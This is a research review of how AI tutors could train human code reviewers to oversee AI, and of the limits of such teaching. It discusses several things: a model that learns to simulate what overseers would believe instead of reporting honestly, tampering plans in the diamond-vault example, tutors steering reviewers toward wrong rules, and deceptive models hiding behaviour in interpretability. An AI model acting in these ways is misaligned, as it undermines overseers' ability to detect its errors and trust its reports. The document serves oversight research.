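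Committing to a judgment before seeing the AI's answer also seems to teach people little by itself. In *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?* (Gajos and Mamykina, 2022), people judged which of two meals contained more of a nutrient. Those who answered before seeing an AI's recommendation and explanation made better decisions, but they did not learn. In *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (Trattner, 2026), 552 Americans practised checking health claims, and about eight days later 474 of them judged new claims without AI. Those who had seen the evidence and committed to a judgment before the AI's verdict did no better than those who had seen the verdict first, and if anything did slightly worse.

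The best reason to keep this step may be that it records the reviewer's unaided verdict at the start of every lesson. The employer can use these verdicts to see whether the reviewer's sensitivity or leniency is changing.

The option to say "I can't tell" is also worth protecting. In an experiment reported in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), people suspended judgment about 35% of the time without AI advice and 1% with it. Paying them for accuracy raised the rate with advice only to 7%. A reviewer who says they don't know can send the code to a colleague. In a test, the reviewer can add a best guess so that evaluators can still calculate d′.

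The tutor should also assess the code before it receives the reviewer's verdict. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, doctors who answered before consulting GPT-4 gave it the case and their own answers together. The researchers had told the model to analyse the case independently, but the transcripts suggest that the doctors' answers influenced it.

Committing first added about a minute to cases that took ten or eleven minutes, or about a minute and a half when the researchers left out doctors who had not followed the instructions.

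### Hints first, then the answer key

If the reviewer's answer is wrong or incomplete, the tutor gives evidence and hints without a verdict. It might show which values the caller controls, then ask the reviewer to follow one of them to the database. Evidence without a verdict helped DeepMind's fact-checkers, and a chatbot that gave only hints avoided the harm that a plain chatbot did to Turkish pupils. In another of Gajos and Mamykina's experiments, people who saw the AI's explanation but no recommendation made better decisions and also learned, and the result held in a second group of 300 people. But the simulated AI was always right, so the experiments don't show what happens when a hint points to the wrong line.

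The reviewer then sees the answer key and an explanation that somebody has checked against it. This matters most when the tutor is wrong. For example, if the tutor hinted that the login check was enough, the reviewer sees a script download a stranger's invoice. The employer can log the conflict and count how often each tutor contradicts the key.

Reviewers could also see that count. In *Verification Learning Theory*, Trattner predicts that people who know an AI makes mistakes will check its work more and therefore learn more, as long as they get correct explanations from another source. If so, a tutor with a published error rate might teach better than one reviewers believe is perfect. No experiment has yet confirmed this prediction.

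### Less help, and tests without any

As a reviewer improves, the tutor gives fewer hints. It could stop hinting about ownership checks once its learner model estimates a more than 95% chance that the reviewer has that skill, and start again if the reviewer later misses one. This should prevent dependence, but the evidence is indirect. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), feedback meant to make people think about their own learning reduced how often they had an AI solve practice problems for them, and they did better on a later test without the AI. Rewarding effort had no significant effect on AI use or test scores. Participants in that experiment chose how much help to take, whereas a tutor that withdraws help would decide for them.

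The reviewer also takes a test without AI, on new items, perhaps every three months. In the pilot for *A Laboratory Experiment on Using Different Financial-Incentivization Schemes in Software-Engineering Experimentation*, the programming examples took people about 8 to 14 minutes each. At 12 minutes per item, a test with 20 flawed and 20 sound items takes eight hours, and one reviewer's result is still imprecise. The employer could spread the test over the three months by mixing about three items a week into the reviewer's real work and automatically blocking planted flaws from reaching the product.

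Planting flaws in real work also affects how people do that work, because people tend to miss things that rarely appear. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, had students search for a letter that appeared in only 10% of displays. Adding displays that always contained the letter, with feedback, helped the students find it in the ordinary displays without raising false alarms. But the benefit depended on how often the added displays showed that particular target. If the planted flaws are all missing ownership checks, they may therefore do little to help people find other kinds of flaw.

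Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, got a less encouraging result with simulated tumours. Compared with having two people check each image, adding many images with planted targets raised both hits and false alarms. People's ability to tell targets from non-targets stayed about the same, so the planted images had mainly made them more willing to report a target. An employer that plants flaws could cause the same shift without any tutor, so it should compare tutored reviewers with others who get the same planted items.

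### Who supplies the tutor and checks the lessons?

The tutor should not be the model whose code the reviewer checks. In the second experiment by Recchia and colleagues, GPT-4's advice for checking its own answers did not help. Using a tutor from another developer only partly solves this problem. Goel and colleagues found that capable models tend to make similar mistakes, whoever built them. On one dataset in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, and models from the same provider made more similar errors.

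In *Autonomous Code Review* (2026), models from different providers reviewed and revised solutions to 12 software issues. Of 40 completed runs, four passed hidden tests, and all four had passed before the review. The experiment was small and involved no human learners, but it is a reason not to assume that a model from another provider will catch the first model's mistakes.

An employer choosing a tutor should therefore consider which flaws it misses as well as who made it. Suppose tutor A finds 90 of 100 planted flaws and tutor B finds 85. Ten of the flaws are the kind that the code-writing model misses when it reviews its own work, and A finds three of these while B finds eight. B is probably the better tutor, because the reviewer's job is to catch what the code-writing model can't.

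The employer could also run several tutors and send any lesson they disagree about to a security engineer. This check would miss mistakes that all the tutors make. *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence as a First-Pass Reader in Fundus Photograph Screening*, a study of eye photographs, makes the point that people, too, can correct an AI's errors only when they don't make the same ones.

People approved every message LearnLM sent, but nobody checked how many mistakes they let through, so human review of lessons has been only partly tested. An engineer could save time by reviewing the general rules a tutor teaches instead of every message, because "a login check is enough" does more harm as a rule than as a remark about one program. Telling the engineer that an AI wrote the lesson may also help them catch mistakes. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*,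 radiologists were more likely to overturn a wrong first opinion when it came from an AI than from a colleague.

Full transcripts let an employer find everyone who received a bad lesson and recheck the code they approved afterwards, though they don't prevent steering. In *DOCUEVAL*, Zhang, Lu and Zhu (2025) describe a tool that logs every evaluation and makes reviewers finish their own evaluation before seeing the AI's. They demonstrated it on one research paper and did not test it with users. The logs would also reveal each reviewer's weaknesses, so they need the same protection as a learner model.

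Choosing a tutor by its errors, using several tutors and tracing bad lessons through transcripts are all still proposals. Researchers have measured how similar models' errors are, but they have not tested whether any of these proposals makes human learners less likely to pick up a tutor's mistakes.

### The missing trial

A trial could randomly assign working code reviewers to four arms:

- no training
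- practice with the answer key alone
- the same practice with a tutor built on the model whose code they review
- the same practice with a tutor from another developer, chosen because it makes different mistakes

The last three arms would get the same items, explanations and study time, so longer study could not explain a difference between them.

Two existing designs come close to such a test. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* proposes a trial for people who check factual claims, with four groups: two get different kinds of AI help, one practices without AI, and one does an unrelated activity. *Althea* (2026) used a similar set of groups and contacted participants again about ten days later. Neither design varies the model behind the AI or checks whether learners pick up its mistakes.

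Both comparison groups are necessary. In a hypothetical example from Trattner's proposal, people who practised with or without AI later score 70%, while those who didn't practise score 60%. The AI group learned something, but no more than it would have from ordinary practice. In the reviewers' trial, that result would favour using the answer key alone, which is cheaper and can't steer anyone unless it is biased.

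All reviewers would take an unassisted test before training, just after it, and again some weeks later. Each test would use new items, and different reviewers would get the sets in different orders so that high scores on an easy set would not be mistaken for progress. The position of a flaw in the code should vary too. *First Come First Served* (2022), a study of how file order affects code review, planted two defects in different files and reversed the order for some participants.

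Evaluators would calculate d′ overall and c separately for each topic and developer. They would also include items that one tutor gets wrong and the other gets right. If each tutor's pupils do worse than the other tutor's pupils on the items their own tutor gets wrong, item difficulty can't be the reason, because both groups judged the same items. Evaluators could also measure how similar two reviewers' errors are, comparing pairs who had the same tutor with pairs who had different tutors or none.

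To test for dependence, evaluators also need to know how reviewers do with AI, so they could supply an assistant on a random selection of extra items. In Trattner's study of health claims, the first four extra items always came with AI and the last four never did. Accuracy was 19 to 28 percentage points lower on the last four, but fatigue could explain some of the drop. Even a drop caused by removing the AI would not prove dependence, since a good assistant also helps people who have never used it before.

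| Outcome | Skill | Dependence | Steering |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| d′ without AI, some weeks later | Higher than with the key alone | Lower than with no training | No higher than with no training |
| Results with AI present | Good | Good | Could be good or bad |
| c, by topic and developer | No shift that favours the tutor's supplier | No consistent shift | Shifts in a consistent direction |
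| Tutor-wrong items | No worse than with the key alone | Worse, with varied mistakes | Worse, with the tutor's mistakes |
| Similarity of errors | Little change | Little change | Higher among people with the same tutor |

A tutor could easily produce a mix of these results, such as a higher d′ overall but repeated mistakes about ownership checks. The employer could then keep the tutor and have a person teach that topic.

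A small fifth arm would show whether the trial can detect steering. The researchers would set its tutor to teach one wrong rule, then correct the rule before the reviewers returned to real code. If the measures did not detect this known case, good results for the other tutors would be less reassuring.

The trial would be expensive. With 40 items per test, the standard error of each reviewer's d′ is about 0.4. Suppose reviewers' true d′ also varies with a standard deviation of 0.4. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.3 between two arms, the number of reviewers needed in each is

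n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.4² + 0.4²) / 0.3² ≈ 56

To allow for a fifth of the reviewers dropping out, the trial would have to recruit 70 per arm, or 280 for the four main arms. Three eight-hour tests each would take up to 6,720 paid hours. Shorter items would cut the cost, as would using the first test to adjust for differences between reviewers. The calculation covers only the overall d′, and comparisons by topic would need more items or more reviewers.

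The researchers should also decide in advance how small a difference in skill would count as none, because a study can fail to detect a loss that occurred.

### What if there is no answer key?

The hardest objection to answer is that this programme works best on tasks where people need little help. If somebody can write an answer key for a kind of AI work, people can already check that work to some extent. At the frontier of knowledge, or on questions of value, there may be no key for correcting the tutor or scoring the trial. Several substitutes can partly replace the key.

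Planted flaws are still useful when nobody can judge the original work. An expert can insert a false step into a long argument without knowing whether the rest is right. If half the reviewers see the original and half see the altered version, skilled reviewers should reject the altered one more often. But this only tests whether reviewers catch the kinds of errors people think to plant, and an advanced AI may make others.

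Later outcomes can show that a verdict was wrong, for example when someone exploits a flaw in code that a reviewer approved. But these outcomes take time to appear, and some attacks go unnoticed. Rejected code never runs, so mistaken rejections stay hidden unless the employer tests some of that code in isolation.

Formal proofs don't depend on the tutor's opinion, but they cover only what somebody has specified. For example, a proof might establish that customers can download only their own invoices, but it can't show whether the company's accountants should have access too.

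Expert panels can judge work that has no single right answer. In the diagnosis trial by Everett and colleagues, most of the score depended on doctors' opinions of the answers, and the graders did not know whether a person or an AI had written them. The graders agreed closely, but experts with the same training may make the same mistakes. A panel is weaker still if its members helped produce the work they judge, as in the study of eye photographs, where the participating readers' own labels contributed to the reference answers. Panel members for a tutoring trial should judge the items independently and not have used the tutor.

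Sometimes no expert can answer the whole question, but specialists can rule out answers in their own fields. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) uses such partial judgments to estimate how accurate an AI is. Suppose each question has k possible answers, and a specialist rules out one wrong answer, with every wrong answer equally likely to be the one. If the AI gives the ruled-out answer in a share q of cases, then

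accuracy = 1 − (k − 1) × q

With five possible answers and a q of 5%, the AI is right about 80% of the time. Evaluators could use the same method to estimate reviewers' accuracy before and after tutoring. But it gives only an average. A reviewer can't use it to check a particular verdict, so it can't replace the answer key during a lesson.

None of these substitutes settles a question of value, because a panel's verdicts reflect its members' own preferences. Evaluators can check for consistency, for instance by swapping the political parties in an answer to see whether the reviewer's verdict changes. They can also randomly assign reviewers to tutors from two different developers. If the two groups start to disagree about what is fair, the tutors are influencing the reviewers' standards, and the people responsible for those standards can decide whether to allow it. This comparison will not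 reveal the influence if both tutors lean the same way.

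## How far can teaching go when the AI knows more than its overseers?

Even a tutor that never steers anyone may be unable to teach overseers enough. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report from the Alignment Research Center, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) ask how people could oversee an AI that knows things about the world that they don't. Among other methods, they consider using AI to improve people's understanding, and they conclude that this could fail even if the teaching AI were honest.

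### The diamond in the vault

Their example is an AI that guards a diamond in a building full of sensors and machinery. The owner can watch the room through a camera but can't operate the machinery, and many action sequences that would stop a thief are too complicated to follow. The AI therefore predicts what the camera would show after each possible sequence. People judge some of the predicted videos, a second model learns to imitate their judgments, and the AI carries out a sequence whose video the second model rates highly.

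Some action sequences produce a good video by swapping the diamond for a fake or tampering with the camera. An AI that predicts the video correctly must in some sense have worked this out, since the tampering determines what the camera shows. Christiano and colleagues want to train the AI to report it. The owner could then reject the plan without understanding the trick, because an honest "no" to "Is the diamond still there?" would be enough.

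A developer could train the AI to answer questions about easy cases, where people know what happened, and hope that it also answers honestly about hard ones. But this training could produce either a "direct translator", which reports what the AI has worked out, or a "human simulator", which predicts what a person would conclude from the video. The two give the same answers whenever people are right, so training on easy cases rewards both equally. If people make mistakes in the training cases, training favours the human simulator, because it reproduces those mistakes.

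### Can AI teach people fast enough?

Developers could train on harder cases if people understood more of them. Suppose a person could think of a hundred weaknesses in the camera's software, and an attack uses one of them. An observer who checks three at random has a 3% chance of checking the right one, so teaching observers about all hundred would help a great deal. But it wouldn't help against an attack that relies on physics no human knows, such as an obscure fact about transistors.

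For attacks like this, Christiano and colleagues consider a strategy they call "have AI help humans improve our understanding". AI assistants would speed up all the ways people learn, including reading, argument and experiment, until people understood the transistors too. This goes well beyond tutoring, since the assistants would also help make the discoveries.

The objection is that explanation may be too expensive. AI systems acquire knowledge through gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts a network's numbers to improve its predictions, whether or not the changes make sense to anyone. People learn through steps they can understand. The two routes may not reach the same knowledge with the same effort. For example, a model that explains why a protein folds as it does might take far more compute to train than one that only predicts its shape. If explaining what the vault's AI knows takes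 many times the resources needed to train it, developers who insist on the explanation will fall behind those who don't.

Christiano and colleagues assume throughout this argument that the assistants are well trained and describe their results honestly. The limit therefore remains even if developers prevent steering.

The report proposes training strategies and looks for any plausible situation in which each would fail. This worst-case argument shows that teaching might not keep up, but not how likely that is or how soon it would happen.

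### Searching for the right lesson

Imitative generalization, a more speculative proposal, is to search for knowledge that people could use rather than wait for them to discover it. *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)* starts from the claim that overseers need access to everything their models have learned, because a model could otherwise produce plans that only look good.

A computer searches through possible changes to people's understanding of the world. A trained model estimates what people would predict after adopting each change, and the search keeps the change that leads to the best predictions. In code review, the computer might search through sets of notes on software security and score each set by how well reviewers who relied on it would predict which programs attackers break into. A note that a login check is enough would score badly, however convincing it sounded.

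Christiano and colleagues object that the best picture of the world may not contain the things people care about, a problem they call ontology mismatch. If the AI keeps track of what is at every point in space, somebody can still work out where the diamond is. But the best predictor might use concepts with no obvious connection to diamonds or robbers. People who adopted those concepts could predict the video very well and still not know whether the diamond was in the room. Similarly, if notes used statistical patterns to predict break-ins and had no concept of ownership, a reviewer couldn't use them to tell whether a customer was allowed to see an invoice.

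Christiano and colleagues compare this to aliens giving us code that simulates our universe. By watching it run, people might eventually find the parts that correspond to everyday objects, and the match might be obvious once found. But the researchers want a procedure that recognises the right match in every case, and they don't have one.

### Better feedback does not guarantee honesty

Teaching could at least help overseers give the AI more accurate feedback on its answers. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves that such feedback can't guarantee honest answers. In one example, an AI learns to label code as correct or incorrect from an engineer's verdicts. Even if every verdict in training is right, the AI may learn to predict what the engineer would say. It will then mislabel code with bugs too subtle for the engineer to notice.

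If the engineer's mistakes in training follow a pattern that the AI can learn, any AI that performs as well as possible in training will imitate the engineer instead of answering honestly. A tutor that taught a whole team the same wrong rule would create such a pattern.

The theorem does not show how often training would go wrong. It covers methods that judge an AI only by its behaviour, so developers who could examine its internal workings might do better. Friedl and colleagues also assume that the AI and its developers share the same concepts, which leaves out ontology mismatch.

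### Grandmasters and AlphaZero

Board games provide some evidence of how much people can learn from an AI that is far ahead of them. AlphaZero is a Google DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried to teach chess concepts drawn from the program to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions.

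The researchers looked for patterns in AlphaZero's internal activity that distinguished the line of play it chose from worse ones. They kept those that a weaker version of AlphaZero could learn from examples and that fitted AlphaZero's games better than human games. The grandmasters solved puzzles based on the concepts these patterns represented, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then solved new puzzles on the same concepts.

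| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after | Reported gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 42 points |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | 25 points |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 16 points |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | 6 points |

(The counts for the fourth grandmaster give a gain of 9 points, not 6.) Together, the four went from 25% to 47%. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and got worse on two.

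In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move, then retreated it to the same square. The pawn move weakened the black king enough for a later queen sacrifice to work. The researchers found it hard to put such concepts into words, so the grandmasters learned from examples alone.

Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept. No comparison group solved both sets of puzzles without the lesson, so the players may have improved because the second set was easier or because they had started looking for stranger moves. Answers counted as correct only if they matched AlphaZero's move, so higher scores could reflect better imitation rather than better judgment. And because the researchers chose concepts that seemed teachable, the results are weak evidence of how much of AlphaZero's knowledge people could learn.

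### Go players after superhuman programs

The evidence from Go is much broader. In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (2023), Shin, Kim and colleagues examined 5.8 million moves professionals played between 1950 and 2021. They used KataGo, a superhuman program, to estimate how much each move reduced the player's chance of winning compared with the program's choice. Move quality changed little for 66 years, then rose sharply after DeepMind's AlphaGo beat a world champion in 2016 and superhuman programs became available the following year.

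Players did more than memorise the programs' moves. Their play also improved among the 60% of moves that differed from KataGo's choice, and after move 20, by which point 99% of games had reached a sequence nobody had played before. Players also got better at departing from tradition. Before the superhuman programs, the first new move in a game reduced the player's chance of winning by about 0.61 percentage points more than other moves did. Afterwards, the difference was about 0.09 points.

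The study is observational, but a natural experiment supports it. Bilalić, Graf and Vaci (2024), in *Computers and chess masters*, report that Go players serving in the Korean army, who had no access to the new programs, did not improve significantly, while players with access did. Seeing an AI's reasoning also seems to matter, since *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (2020) found that professionals learned once they could observe that reasoning, not just the AI's moves.

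Even so, professionals remain far behind the programs. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* reports that no human has passed 3,900 in Elo rating, a measure often used for strength in Go, while AlphaGo Zero reached 5,185. By the usual formula, a player 1,285 points behind would win about one game in 1,600. According to Bilalić and colleagues, another study found that the improvement in human moves levelled off at about two percentage points in less than two years.

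Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026), in *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, found a smaller gap in the positions that players create. They measured entanglement, or how far the unsettled parts of a board depend on one another. Professionals' positions are more entangled than they used to be, but still slightly less entangled than those of neural-network programs. The paper suggests that limited working memory explains this difference, but does not test it. Professionals also make more errors as fights accumulate, while programs in computer tournaments seem to keep their error rates low. The rise in entanglement began around 2008, so superhuman programs can't fully explain it.

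In chess, a stronger AI doesn't always produce a jump in human skill. Bilalić and colleagues analysed 11.6 million decisions by elite players and found that play improved mostly steadily over four decades, and that the newest kind of engine has so far had no significant effect on the best players.

Go players also have advantages that overseers often lack. They get a definite result after every game, and they were already experts when the programs arrived. They learned to play better moves, but overseers need to notice when the AI is wrong, which none of these studies tested.

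### Stronger models are not always better teachers

A model may be able to solve a problem without being able to teach people how. *When Models Know More Than They Can Explain* (Shi, Jimenez and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 118 people, who discussed strategies for a problem with a language model and then had to carry out a solution alone. Models with higher benchmark scores generally led to better results, but there were some clear exceptions.

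An employer therefore can't choose a tutor by its benchmark scores. Shi and colleagues conclude that developers need to train models specifically to transfer knowledge. In their study, people discussed a problem with a model and then worked on it alone, which separates what people can do with the model's ideas from what the model can do for them. Because people worked alone only on the problem they had just discussed, the study doesn't show whether they would do better on a new one.

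### When the model teaches people about itself

In the vault case, the most useful lesson would be about the AI's own plans. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (Kim, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025) proposes that language models should teach people how the models work. In agentic interpretability, the model talks with the user, keeps track of what they understand, and helps them form a more accurate picture of it. Most interpretability research instead examines a model's internals from outside. Keeping track of what the user understands requires a learner model, which carries the same risks as any other learner model.

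A code reviewer might ask the model that wrote the invoice code which security checks it tends to leave out. The model could give examples and, if the reviewer confuses logins with permissions, explain the difference. When a model's concept has no human name, Kim and colleagues suggest giving it a new word and teaching the concept through puzzles. AlphaZero's concepts would be a natural place to try this, since Schut's team struggled to describe them.

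Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the approach depends on the model's cooperation. A deceptive model could leave out the behaviour that matters most, so they consider direct inspection a better fit for high-stakes safety work. An honest model could also be wrong about itself.

One proposed way to make deception harder is "open-model surgery". Researchers would question the model while switching parts of it off or amplifying them, and compare its explanations with what actually changed. A deceptive model would have to keep its explanations consistent with this evidence. The idea is untested, and an employer who rents a model over the internet usually can't do it.

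Such lessons are also hard to evaluate. Each person gets a different lesson because the conversation depends on their replies, and possibly nobody can directly check an explanation of superhuman knowledge. An evaluator can still test whether people predict the model's behaviour better after the lesson.

### Is judging easier than producing?

Overseers might not need to know everything the AI knows. A diner can tell that a soup is too salty without being able to cook. In the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, the alignment researcher Jan Leike applies this idea to code. People are bad at finding every bug in a large program, but when a model points to a possible bug, checking whether it is real is much easier. With the invoice flaw, for example, once somebody suggests changing the number in the web address, the reviewer can try it.

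Confirming one flaw in code is much easier than confirming that there are none. If a reviewer can open a stranger's invoice, the code is unsafe, but approving the code means ruling out every way of attacking it. When the model points out no flaws, the reviewer is left with that harder task.

In *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, John Wentworth says the belief that checking is easier than generating comes from NP, which computer scientists define, roughly, as the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check. Guessing a password is hard, for example, but checking a guess is easy. Because NP includes only problems with easy checking, it can't show that checking is easy elsewhere. Jason Wei gives counterexamples in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*. Checking every fact in an essay can take longer than writing it, and a diet that anyone could invent in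 a minute would take years to test.

Overseers can avoid part of this problem by refusing work that is hard to judge. A reviewer could send back tangled code and ask for a version that makes every ownership check in one place. This works when a simpler version exists and does the job almost as well. In the vault example, though, every plan that stops the cleverest thieves may be incomprehensible, and Christiano and colleagues worry that somebody may use such a plan despite the risks.

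How much teaching helps also depends on the kind of research. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Joe Carlsmith distinguishes research that tries to improve a measurable score, ordinary empirical science, and conceptual research, which is the hardest to evaluate. Teaching probably helps most in empirical science, where people have a good record of evaluating one another's work and can learn to do it. It helps less when research is judged by a score, because reading a score takes little skill. In conceptual research, experts may disagree about what a good answer would look like, so a tutor may have no agreed standard to teach.

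### Proofs that a computer can check

In mathematics, people can rely on a theorem even if no human understands its proof. A proof checker, which is a program such as Lean, confirms that each step of a formally written proof follows from the steps before it, so people don't have to trust the AI that wrote the proof. For this kind of work, it doesn't matter if the AI knows far more than a tutor could teach.

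Even when a machine checks the proof, somebody has to understand what the theorem means. Suppose an AI proves that the invoice program returns a file only if its owner's number matches the caller's number. If the program takes the caller's number from a hidden form field, which the caller can change, the proof is correct but the invoices are still exposed. Overseers therefore need less training in finding bad steps and more in spotting theorems that leave out something important. The claim that the diamond is still in the vault is even harder to verify, because nobody knows how to state it completely in terms of the AI's picture of the world.

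A result can also be correct without its authors understanding it. For this reason, STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, now requires each 2027 submission to have a video in which an author explains the work. In *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026), the program committee says that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them.
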